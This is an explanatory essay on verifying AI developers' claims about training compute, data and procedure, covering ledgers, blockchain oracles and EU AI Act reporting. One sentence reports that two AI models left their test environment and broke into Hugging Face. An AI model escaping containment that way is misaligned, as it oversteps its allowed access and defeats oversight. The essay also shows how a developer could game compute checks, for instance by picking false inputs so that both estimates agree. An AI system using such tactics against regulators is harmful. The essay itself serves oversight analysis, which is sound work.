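# Verifying claims about AI training runs when a ledger records only what it is told

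## Claims about training runs and what a ledger can show

Developers of large AI models make claims about how much computing a model took, what data went into it, and which safety steps they followed. Some laws and proposed international agreements attach duties to these claims, so somebody has to check them. One suggestion is to write the claims into a ledger, an append-only record whose past entries nobody can change without detection. A ledger can be a blockchain or a signed log on an ordinary server, with copies held by others. Both kinds protect a claim from later alteration, but neither can establish whether the claim was true when it was entered. Blockchain researchers call this the oracle problem, and it is acute for AI training because almost everything a regulator wants to know about happens inside machines that the developer owns or rents.

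### What happens in a training run

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights from data. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They start random, and the training program improves them in steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, runs the model on them to get predictions (a language model predicts the next token, or fragment of text), measures how far off the predictions were, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, which engineers call the loss. A large run repeats this many thousands of times over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips that exchange intermediate results over a fast network. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights at that step, so that a crash does not force the run to start over.

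It is not always obvious what counts as one training run. Developers follow the long first stage, pretraining, with further stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage. A correct figure for pretraining can therefore leave out much of what made the model. A run can also take place at more than one site. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers can divide one run among several data centres with little loss of efficiency. An inspector would then have to work out whether computations in different buildings and different months belong to the same model.

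### The claims that rules turn on

The most familiar claim about a training run is how much compute it used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in training. A rule can use this amount as a threshold above which extra duties apply, or as a ceiling. Compute is an attractive measure mostly because it depends on physical hardware. Large-scale training needs large clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data and algorithms that anyone can copy, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists.

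Counting FLOP takes care because a run may build on weights from earlier runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording the computation behind it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the random starting weights and add up the recorded computation, provided the tracking is detailed enough to avoid counting anything twice. The totals may also be smaller than many people suppose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this to suggest that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to build dangerous models, or might be already.

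A developer may claim that its training data included particular files, contained no more than a given number of files, or did not contain certain material. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give prohibited biological sequences as an example of material a developer might claim was absent. Claims about procedure concern the code, the settings and the order of events. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record, including training scripts, software versions, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size, the type of chip, and the start and end times. A rule about procedure might require tests for dangerous capabilities each time training compute passes another milestone. Location matters because laws stop at borders, and the UN board warns that developers can avoid checks that depend on the hardware's location by renting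 data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

The remaining type of claim is that something did not happen. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that a coalition led by the United States and China should limit the size of training runs. Such a limit would do little unless the parties could rule out undeclared runs. A milder case is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying the pretraining of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic could sign that statement and enter it on a ledger, but the entry would not show what its chips were used for in December.

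### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

Suppose that a fictional developer, Larch, finishes a run and publishes this entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Hash beginning 7c1e and ending b204 |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Date of entry | 3 March |
| Signature | Made with Larch's private key |

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per weight per token. For 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Running 10,000 chips for 52 days, with each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, gives about the same total.

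A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A published hash can therefore serve as a commitment that binds Larch to one exact dataset, which can stay secret until someone challenges it. Larch then hands over the files, and the challenger hashes them and compares the result with the published hash. Outsiders may still be able to identify a dataset they can guess, such as a well-known public one, by hashing it and looking for a match, so careful designs mix a long random number into the data first.

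A Merkle tree lets Larch prove that one file belonged to a dataset without disclosing the others. Suppose the dataset has four files, A, B, C and D. Larch hashes each file, then hashes the results for A and B together and those for C and D together. It then hashes these two into a single value, the root, which it publishes as the hash of the dataset. To prove later that C belonged to the dataset, Larch discloses C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The checker recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The proof stays short as the dataset grows. Fifteen trillion tokens may fill a million files, and a proof for one of them takes about 20 hashes. Proving that a forbidden file was not in the dataset is harder. Larch would have to reveal everything, or sort the entries beforehand so that a checker can see a gap where the file would have been. Even then,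 a copy of the forbidden text with one comma altered would go undetected.

The signature ties the entry to a key. Larch keeps a private key secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. Showing that the holder is Larch takes separate evidence, normally a certificate from someone the reader already trusts. Without a chain of certificates, a reader knows only that some key signed the hash, a point Gloria Z (2026) makes about signatures made by chips in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

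An append-only log puts entries in order. In the simplest design, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. This helps only if someone other than Larch holds a copy of a recent hash. An operator with the only copy could rebuild the whole chain overnight with any dates it chose. Once outsiders hold a copy of a hash, the entries it covers must have existed by the time they copied it. The outsiders can be blockchain nodes or a few auditors who record hashes in a spreadsheet.

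### What a later reader can check

A reader who checks Larch's entry two years later can establish that nobody has altered it, that it existed by a certain date, and that the holder of Larch's key signed it. If Larch opens the dataset, the reader can also confirm that its files match the hash. Larch therefore cannot secretly substitute a cleaner dataset after a scandal or lower its compute figure when a new threshold comes into force. If the entry turns out to be false, the signature is evidence of who made it.

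None of this shows that the entry matches what ran on the chips. Larch may have hashed one dataset and trained on another. It may have understated the compute tenfold, through fraud or a spreadsheet error, and the signature would still be valid. It may have done a second run without recording it. The date shows only when the entry was made, and the run could have ended months earlier. The UN board's brief states that the self-reporting duties governments have created so far do not replace outside verification.

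Record-keeping software helps a little with verification. The scheme in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* binds signed claims to the hash of the finished model file, so a company downloading the model knows that the claims refer to this file rather than another with the same name. The company must still trust whoever signed the claims to have told the truth. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that goes further. Engineers submit the model, dataset and settings to a platform, which records hashes and signatures during training. This makes it harder for an engineer to hash one dataset and train on another. But the evidence is only as trustworthy as the platform's operator, and the current version handles classification and regression on tables and images, which is far from training frontier language models. A developer with its own data centres would be both engineer and operator, and could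 run a job outside the platform.

### Prover, verifier and three questions

Work on AI verification borrows two terms from computer security: the "prover", who runs the hardware and makes the claim, and the "verifier", who checks it. In Baker and colleagues' account, the prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Harack and colleagues assume that the prover cheats whenever it expects to get away with it. That assumption seems right for agreements between rival states, but it may be too harsh for routine corporate reporting, where honest error is probably more common than cheating.

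Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into subgoals, which can be summarized as three questions about any record. A treaty might, for example, cap every model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and ban certain virus sequences from training data.

The first question is accuracy: did Larch do what the entry describes, on that dataset and with that much compute? The second is compliance, since an accurate entry can describe a violation. Larch might correctly publish the hash of a dataset that contains the banned sequences and hope that nobody asks to see the dataset. (Baker and colleagues set aside whether the cap and the ban make anyone safer.) The third is completeness. Suppose Larch enters its run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then resumes from the last checkpoint and trains for as long again without making an entry. The entry is accurate and the declared run obeys the treaty, but Larch has a model trained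 with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the cap. Larch could do the extra training in a data centre that the verifier knows about or in one that it doesn't, and the two cases call for different kinds of search.

A verifier needs good answers to all three, because a prover intent on cheating will target the weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. They acknowledge that this ignores small violations spread across several parts, which can add up to a large one.

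Completeness is usually the hardest to establish. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of many kinds. Accounting for compute partly addresses this problem, because chips are finite and the more of their time the declared work takes up, the less is left for anything else. But if Larch owns 100,000 chips of the kind described above and the verifier can account for 95 per cent of their time, the remainder is equivalent to 5,000 chips working around the clock, enough to repeat the example run in 104 days. This calculation also covers only the chips that the verifier knows exist.

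### Why developers do not simply open their systems

Inspectors with full access to the code, data and logs could check many claims about a training run directly. But developers have reasons to keep inspectors out even when they have nothing to hide.

Trade secrets are the first concern, because a full declaration in the scheme of Baker and colleagues would include weights, training data and training code. These are most of what makes an AI company valuable, and a rival who obtained the weights would have the model without paying for the run. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that laboratories rarely share even the trend of their pretraining loss over time. Users also have an interest in confidentiality, since datasets and usage logs can contain their personal information. Gloria Z counts the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst ways such governance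 could fail.

Inspection also creates a security risk, because each inspector with access to the weights is another route by which they could leak. The stakes are higher between states, and Harack and colleagues treat the tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements. A list of chip locations that helps a verifier count chips would also help an enemy choose targets. They cite Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers could use what they learned to attack his regime. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore ambiguous evidence, although a treaty can define refusal itself as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

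Verifiers also have information to keep secret. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*, and a prover who sees the questions in advance can train the model to answer them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates its compute, and sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The company's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this work has begun. However, Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily, and it is hard to picture the Chinese government relying on evaluators invited by an American company, or the American government relying on evaluators invited by a Chinese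 one.

Technical proposals therefore try to verify claims about a data centre's computations without disclosing the data. In the version Harack and colleagues describe, hardware in the prover's data centre produces commitments to the code and data as the computation proceeds. The prover later brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. There an agreed program checks whether the data match the commitments and comply with the rule, and releases only the result. The scheme depends on the hardware that makes the commitments. If the prover can choose what goes into the hash, they can commit to the wrong dataset, and the neutral data centre will not detect the substitution.

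## Blockchain oracles: how outside facts get onto a ledger

Blockchain programmers faced the problem of connecting records to the world years ago, when they wanted to make payments depend on events outside the ledger. They do this with smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain and run by all the computers, or nodes, that maintain it. For example, a smart contract might hold an insurer's money and pay a farmer if less than 40 mm of rain falls in June. Every node has to reach the same result, so the contract can use only data already on the chain. If the nodes each checked a weather website, they might get different answers, even a second apart. A person or system, called an oracle, therefore has to put the rainfall figure on the chain.

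### The oracle problem

The nodes of a blockchain can check facts that are recorded on the chain. When someone tries to spend a bitcoin, for example, each node can look through the chain to see whether they have already spent it. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that physical goods are different. If someone pays for an item in cryptocurrency, the chain records the payment, but nothing on it shows whether the seller shipped the item. A sensor that registers deliveries might be faulty, and a person might enter a false report by mistake or on purpose. The guide adds that all digital systems have this weakness, so an ordinary database is no better at catching a false entry.

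*Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) describes an oracle as connecting a data source to a smart contract through a communication channel. The data may be wrong at the source even if the channel works perfectly, or the channel may fail through malfunction, tampering or collusion. Either failure is serious because the oracle's data skips the consensus procedure that ordinary transactions go through. For example, if a contract pays a farmer when the oracle enters 35 mm of rain, the nodes agree only on what the oracle entered, and the contract pays whether or not that much rain fell.

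### Proving which website a figure came from

Cryptography helps most with the channel. Suppose Alice wants to prove to a lender that her bank's website lists her credit score as over 700. A screenshot is easy to forge. TLS, the encryption that browsers use for secure websites, confirms at the start of a session that Alice has reached the bank, but after that her browser and the bank protect their messages with secret keys that both of them hold. Alice can be sure that a message came from the bank, because nobody else has the keys and she knows she didn't write it. But the lender can't rule out that Alice used the same keys to make it up.

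Town Crier solves this by keeping the keys away from Alice. It runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip that isolates a program and can sign a report of which program it loaded. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, describes the steps. Alice sends the program the web address, the question and her password in encrypted form. The program logs in over TLS, fetches the page, checks whether the score is over 700 and outputs only the answer and the chip's signed report. The lender learns nothing else about Alice's finances, and she can't alter the page.

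Town Crier's guarantee depends on the chip, so the lender has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protections, for instance by tampering with the machine. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) write in *DECO* that a single broken TEE could also expose what users send and receive, including passwords. They note that using several TEEs would protect better against false answers, but not against leaks.

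DECO, the system they propose instead, needs no special hardware. Alice and an oracle node open the session with the bank together, using a cryptographic method that gives each of them only part of the key that authenticates messages. The bank's server needs no changes and treats them as one ordinary visitor. Alice sends her query with the node's help, receives the reply and commits to it. She still lacks the node's part of the key, so she can't have forged the reply. The node then releases its part, and Alice produces a zero-knowledge proof that the reply gives her score as over 700. The proof also has to cover where on the page the number appears, because otherwise Alice could present a genuine 750 from the line for her husband's score as her own. In tests over a wide-area network, opening the session took 2.85 seconds and the query 2.52 seconds, and proofs for three sample applications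 took between 3 and 13 seconds.

The lender has to trust that the oracle node isn't colluding with Alice, since together they hold the whole key. A smart contract can reduce this risk by consulting several nodes. In a faster version, Alice's traffic passes through the node, but Allen and colleagues warn that an attacker who can reroute internet traffic could defeat it.

Both systems prove where a figure came from, but not that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues assume that the server is honest and treat whatever it returns as true. Allen and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a weather site. An oracle can ensure that a report of rain in New York came from the site, but not that it rained. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good substitute for direct proof. It is a better substitute when the source decides the fact than when it only reports it, as a weather site does. *Can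 Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) gives the example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which puts signed academic records on the Bitcoin blockchain. A university decides who holds its degrees, so its signature practically settles the matter.

### Many reporters, and money at stake

Another remedy is to use several reporters. Allen and colleagues describe a common design in which a committee of nodes fetches the figure independently, perhaps from different sources, and a rule combines the answers. The simplest good rule is to take the median. Suppose seven nodes report a price. Four honest ones report 99, 100, 100 and 101, and three dishonest ones report 1,000. The median is 101, which is within the honest range. If one of the four honest nodes were dishonest too and reported 1,000, the median would be 1,000. The median of 2f + 1 reports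 stays within the honest range if at most f of them are false. Committees often rely on a stricter assumption, that fewer than a third of the members are malicious, because the nodes also have to agree with each other over a network.

Using several reporters only works if they are separate. Orisi, an early oracle for Bitcoin, did this, but Caldarelli points out that its reporters could collude and that, because they were anonymous, one person could pose as many (a Sybil attack). Taking the median doesn't help either if all the honest reporters read the same faulty source. An oracle can also average prices over time so that a brief spike has little effect, but the spike may have been the true price.

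Many oracles give reporters a financial reason to be honest. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) surveys voting systems in which voters put down deposits with their answers. Voters who match the outcome of the vote earn a reward, and the others pay a penalty. The most profitable answer is therefore the one everyone else gives, whether it is true or false.

UMA, the oracle behind many bets on the prediction market Polymarket, holds a vote only when an answer is disputed. Anyone can propose an answer and post a bond, and the answer stands if nobody objects. An objector must also post a bond, and holders of UMA's tokens then vote in proportion to their holdings. This takes little work when the truth is obvious, but it assumes that no group with a stake in the answer controls the vote. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a blog post by Gensyn, which is developing a rival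 design, gives reasons to doubt that assumption. One holder with more than 25 per cent of the tokens forced through a ruling that Ukraine had agreed a minerals deal with the United States, without any evidence of a deal, and $7 million in bets settled accordingly. The post also cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026, which found that nine wallets held nearly half the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over a year, at least one voter had an open bet on the question they were judging. Requiring a larger majority to overturn an answer would protect false answers as well as true ones. If the threshold were 95 per cent, anyone with slightly more than 5 per cent of the vote could keep a false answer in place.

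The deposit needed to deter lying also depends on the chance of exposure. A liar gains G if nobody exposes the lie and loses a deposit D if someone does, which happens with probability p. Lying loses money on average only if pD is greater than (1 − p)G. Deterring a lie worth $1 million therefore takes a deposit of about $111,000 when p is 90 per cent and about $99 million when p is 1 per cent.

### The Mango Markets case

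In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg withdrew over $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts. According to a complaint by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and built large positions in a contract whose value followed the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. The securities regulator, the SEC (2023), alleges that one account sold these contracts and the other bought them. Mango's oracle took the price of MNGO from three other exchanges. Few people traded the token, so large purchases could move its price a long way. Eisenberg bought heavily on all three exchanges, and the oracle's price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes. The buying account's position was then worth enough, on paper, to serve as collateral for withdrawing most of other users' deposits. Eisenberg later returned about $67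 million.

In the CFTC's account, somebody really had paid the prices the oracle reported, and nobody broke into it or forged its data. A TLS proof for each exchange would have been valid. Having three sources didn't help, because one person with enough money could move them all at once. Averaging over time would have helped a good deal. If the price had been 13 times its normal level for half an hour, the average over 24 hours would have risen by only 25 per cent. But a daily average also responds slowly to a real price collapse, which could also lose money for an exchange that lends against the token.

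The Justice Department announced that a jury had convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The trial judge later threw out two of the convictions and acquitted Eisenberg on the remaining charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The judge found that the evidence didn't support the jury's finding that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango. That fits how the scheme worked, because Eisenberg could change the price itself and didn't need to lie to the oracle about it.

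### When the developer is the only witness

Some oracle failures are easy to spot because prices and temperatures have many observers. In April 2026, a trader won more than $21,000 on a bet about the temperature in Paris, which was settled using readings from one airport sensor. Gensyn reports that the readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and that the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. Without those other sources, the readings might have been accepted as accurate.

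There may be no independent measurements of a private training run. The ledger entry for Larch, the fictional developer, gives its training compute as 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Larch trained in its own data centre, it could use DECO to prove that this figure appears on an internal web page. But Larch owns the server, so anyone relying on the figure would still have to trust Larch.

The method is more useful if Larch rented its chips. The example run used 10,000 chips for 52 days, or about 12.5 million chip-hours, and Larch could prove, without revealing the price, that its cloud provider's billing page shows this total. The provider has its own reasons to count the hours correctly, so this would be real evidence. Multiplying the hours by the chips' top speed would give an upper limit on the compute bought through that account. The bill wouldn't show what data Larch used, or whether it had another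 account with a different provider.

A committee of seven nodes is no more reliable than a single node if they all read the same statement from Larch, since they will all report the same number and the median will be that number. The nodes would need their own access to the run, for example through the data centre's electricity records, an inspector on site, or a network tap that copies or hashes the traffic between chips. Deposits also depend on outsiders being able to check the entry. If a false entry saves Larch $50 million and outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of proving it false, the deposit would have to be about $5 billion to deter this. Token holders asked to settle a dispute would have little evidence to judge by.

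The closest parallel among blockchain projects may be a dairy cooperative in northern Italy, described in Caldarelli's 2022 paper, that put production data on a blockchain to help customers recognise counterfeits. The cooperative controls the data and hires the consultant who uploads it. Caldarelli sees no reason to presume that data from such a company is reliable, and thinks a company is unlikely to volunteer facts that damage its image. The project therefore recorded only cheeses whose origin an outside certification body had confirmed. This seems sensible, because the certifier has a long history and a reputation to protect, but most of the assurance then comes from the certifier and little from the blockchain. Certification also doesn't cover cheese that the cooperative never submits, so the record may be incomplete.

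### A record of provenance is not proof of it

Some companies promote blockchains as a way to make AI trustworthy by recording where a model's training data came from. Allen and colleagues include this among the misconceptions in their survey. Their basic objection is that a record of provenance doesn't prove what the training dataset contained. They also argue that even a complete and correct list of the data wouldn't be enough to predict how the model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment matter too. Someone who knew all of this and repeated the training would probably still get different weights, because most training involves randomness. Even with the original weights, there is no generally effective way to find a backdoor that someone planted during training.

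The survey concludes that checking weights against a training pipeline is infeasible "even in principle". This may be too strong, since a verifier could repeat short stretches of a run and accept small differences. The points about behaviour and backdoors also matter less for a rule that only limits compute or bans certain data, because the basic objection is enough there.

Better equipment doesn't necessarily keep false claims off a ledger. Some cameras sign each photograph to show that it came from a real device, but Allen and colleagues point out that someone could use one to photograph an AI-generated image on a good monitor. The signature would be valid, and so would a blockchain entry containing the photograph's hash. They describe the blockchain's contribution as "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth".

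They think stronger evidence of provenance is possible. In the design they favour, oracles bring in data from named websites, training runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the chip signs a statement of which sources supplied the data and which program ran. One of their examples is a medical model trained on records that patients fetch from their own hospitals' websites. This evidence is better than a developer's word because it comes from the machine that did the training. But a TEE can slow down data-heavy training considerably, and the statement covers only the training done inside it.

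### What the ledger still adds

A ledger entry has a fixed date and can't be quietly revised, which is most useful when other evidence turns up later. Suppose that two years after the run, a former employee of Larch produces electricity bills that suggest it used three times the declared compute. Larch can't change its entry to fit the bills, so it has to explain the difference. Similarly, if Larch has to commit to its whole dataset before an auditor picks a sample of files to open, it can't prepare clean versions of just those files.

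Yaga and colleagues prefer to call blockchains tamper-evident and tamper-resistant rather than "immutable", which they say isn't strictly true. A longer competing chain can replace the most recent blocks. Where a consortium runs the blockchain, its members can agree to replace as many blocks as they like. An abandoned blockchain makes a poor historical record, because an attacker can easily overpower the few nodes that remain. For a treaty that has to last for decades, having rival governments each keep a copy of the ledger probably matters more than using a blockchain.

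Allen and colleagues mention certificate transparency as a case where append-only logs work well. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and an impostor who obtains one for a site can pose as that site. Public logs list issued certificates, so a site's owner can look for any they never requested. The owner is an independent witness who knows which certificates they requested and has a reason to check. Leaving a certificate out of the logs doesn't help the impostor much, since major browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without proof of logging. By contrast, a model works just as well if its training run was never recorded.

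## The EU AI Act: training compute reported by the developer

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to a compute figure that developers calculate themselves. They report it to the European Commission rather than recording it in a ledger. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is in much the same position as a reader of Larch's ledger entry. It has a dated statement from a known company, and most of the evidence for that statement comes from the same company.

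### What developers have to report

The Act places its heaviest duties for AI models on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains these duties.

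The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, this period starts when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever is earlier. Recital 112, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that developers allocate compute well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining, between a few days and two weeks before the run begins. A notification at that point can only be a forecast, so they recommend a more detailed report after training and another once the model is final.

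A separate duty, in Article 53 and Annex XI, also covers smaller models. Developers of general-purpose models must document training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. The AI Office sees the compute documentation only if it asks, so a developer that puts its total at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under that threshold, can keep the calculation in its own files until the Office requests it.

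### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to a Chinese account of the new powers by 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An amending law has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it didn't delay these powers over general-purpose models.

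The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

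Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, 3 per cent is €1.5 billion. As with an oracle's deposit, the deterrent depends on the chance of exposure. If a false report has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed, the expected fine is about €15 million, which outweighs only gains smaller than that.

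The office's power to evaluate models is of limited help in checking reported compute. An evaluator with access to the model could count its parameters but couldn't tell from the weights how many tokens were used in training, so the office would still need the developer's records for that.

The EU's dependence on companies for information has already drawn some criticism. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports. In that case Hugging Face could have raised the alarm, but if a developer understates its training compute, there may be nobody outside the company who knows.

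### Calculating compute from the model

The first way to estimate training compute uses the size of the model and the amount of data. When a language model processes a token, each parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. This costs about twice as much, or four more operations per parameter. The total is therefore:

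Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the Act's threshold.

The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a text to each other, and the omitted amount grows with the length of the text. This matters little for Llama, because only about 5 per cent of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the short formula's result is about 6 per cent too low.

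A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. If an eighth of the parameters are active, an engineer who enters the full number will overstate the compute eightfold. Parameters frozen during a training stage need about four operations per token instead of six.

### Calculating compute from the chips

The second way starts with the hardware:

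Training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier calculations to finish.

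Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama, according to Meta's technical paper as cited by Erben and colleagues. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the cluster performs about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and would need about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days, to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The 68 days are calculated from the first estimate of Llama's compute, so they can check that estimate only when compared with how long the run actually took. Even then, the check depends heavily on utilisation, since the same run would take 136 days at 20 per cent and 45 days at 60 per cent. A regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates could accept totals that differ by a factor of three.

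The peak speed in the formula also has to match the number format used in training, because chips such as the H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but entered the 16-bit speed would report about half the true total, unless it had also measured utilisation against the 16-bit speed.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. It works for any training technique and discloses less about the model's design and data, which companies guard closely. But it can't separate different uses of the same chips or count work done on another company's machines. The parameter method can assign compute to each stage of training, but the regulator has to understand every stage to check the total.

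### What belongs in the total

Two honest developers could also report different totals if they disagree about what to count. Recital 111 of the Act counts compute used to improve a model's capabilities before release, including compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data written by other models. Erben and colleagues would generally leave synthetic data out. They argue that a developer can reuse it for other models, and that it is hard to establish how much compute went into each example. One company might keep one generated answer in ten and another one in a hundred, so similar examples could take very different amounts of compute to produce.

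Erben and colleagues would also exclude failed experiments and abandoned versions of a model, and count all the computation that directly updates the weights of the released model. This rule is still hard to apply in some cases. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be 10²⁶, or 10²⁵ if only the largest component counts. They recommend counting only the largest because it is more practical. They acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute, but have seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

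A fixed definition would remove much of this variation. Without one, a regulator who finds a tenfold discrepancy can't immediately tell whether the developer lied about the run or applied a different rule.

### Checking one estimate against the other

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates from every developer and compare them. Across 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, and earlier work found that they usually agree within a factor of 2 even when researchers have to guess some inputs. A gap of more than tenfold, or a conflict with other information from the developer, would be evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the numbers behind each estimate.

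Comparing the calculated compute with a hardware estimate is an easy way to catch mistakes. If someone enters the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of the active ones, the result will be far higher than the hardware estimate. The comparison would also catch a developer who understates one figure and forgets to adjust the others.

Comparing the two formulas doesn't catch a careful liar, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Larch wants to report its run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as under the threshold. It used 15 trillion tokens, and its chips ran at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. It could tell the AI Office that it used 7.5 trillion tokens and that the chips ran at 20 per cent of peak. Both formulas would then give about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because Larch chose the inputs to make them agree.

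Larch would need to understate its training compute by a factor of only 1.8 to escape the presumption, and even honest estimates can differ by a factor of up to 2. The tenfold test is far too coarse for a model this close to the threshold. A developer that used 10²⁷ FLOP would find it much harder to escape the presumption, because it would have to explain away 99 per cent of its computation.

How the regulator combines the estimates also matters. In their annex, Erben and colleagues propose taking the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. The harmonic mean of two numbers is always less than twice the smaller one, so a developer that lowered its parameter estimate to 5 × 10²⁴ would fall below the threshold however large its hardware estimate was. Larch could report its chips honestly, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and understate its tokens so that the other estimate came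 to 6.9 × 10²⁴. The mean would be just under 10²⁵, and the estimates would differ by a factor of 2.6, which is unusual but nowhere near ten. Using the larger estimate would close this loophole but would draw in a few more models by mistake.

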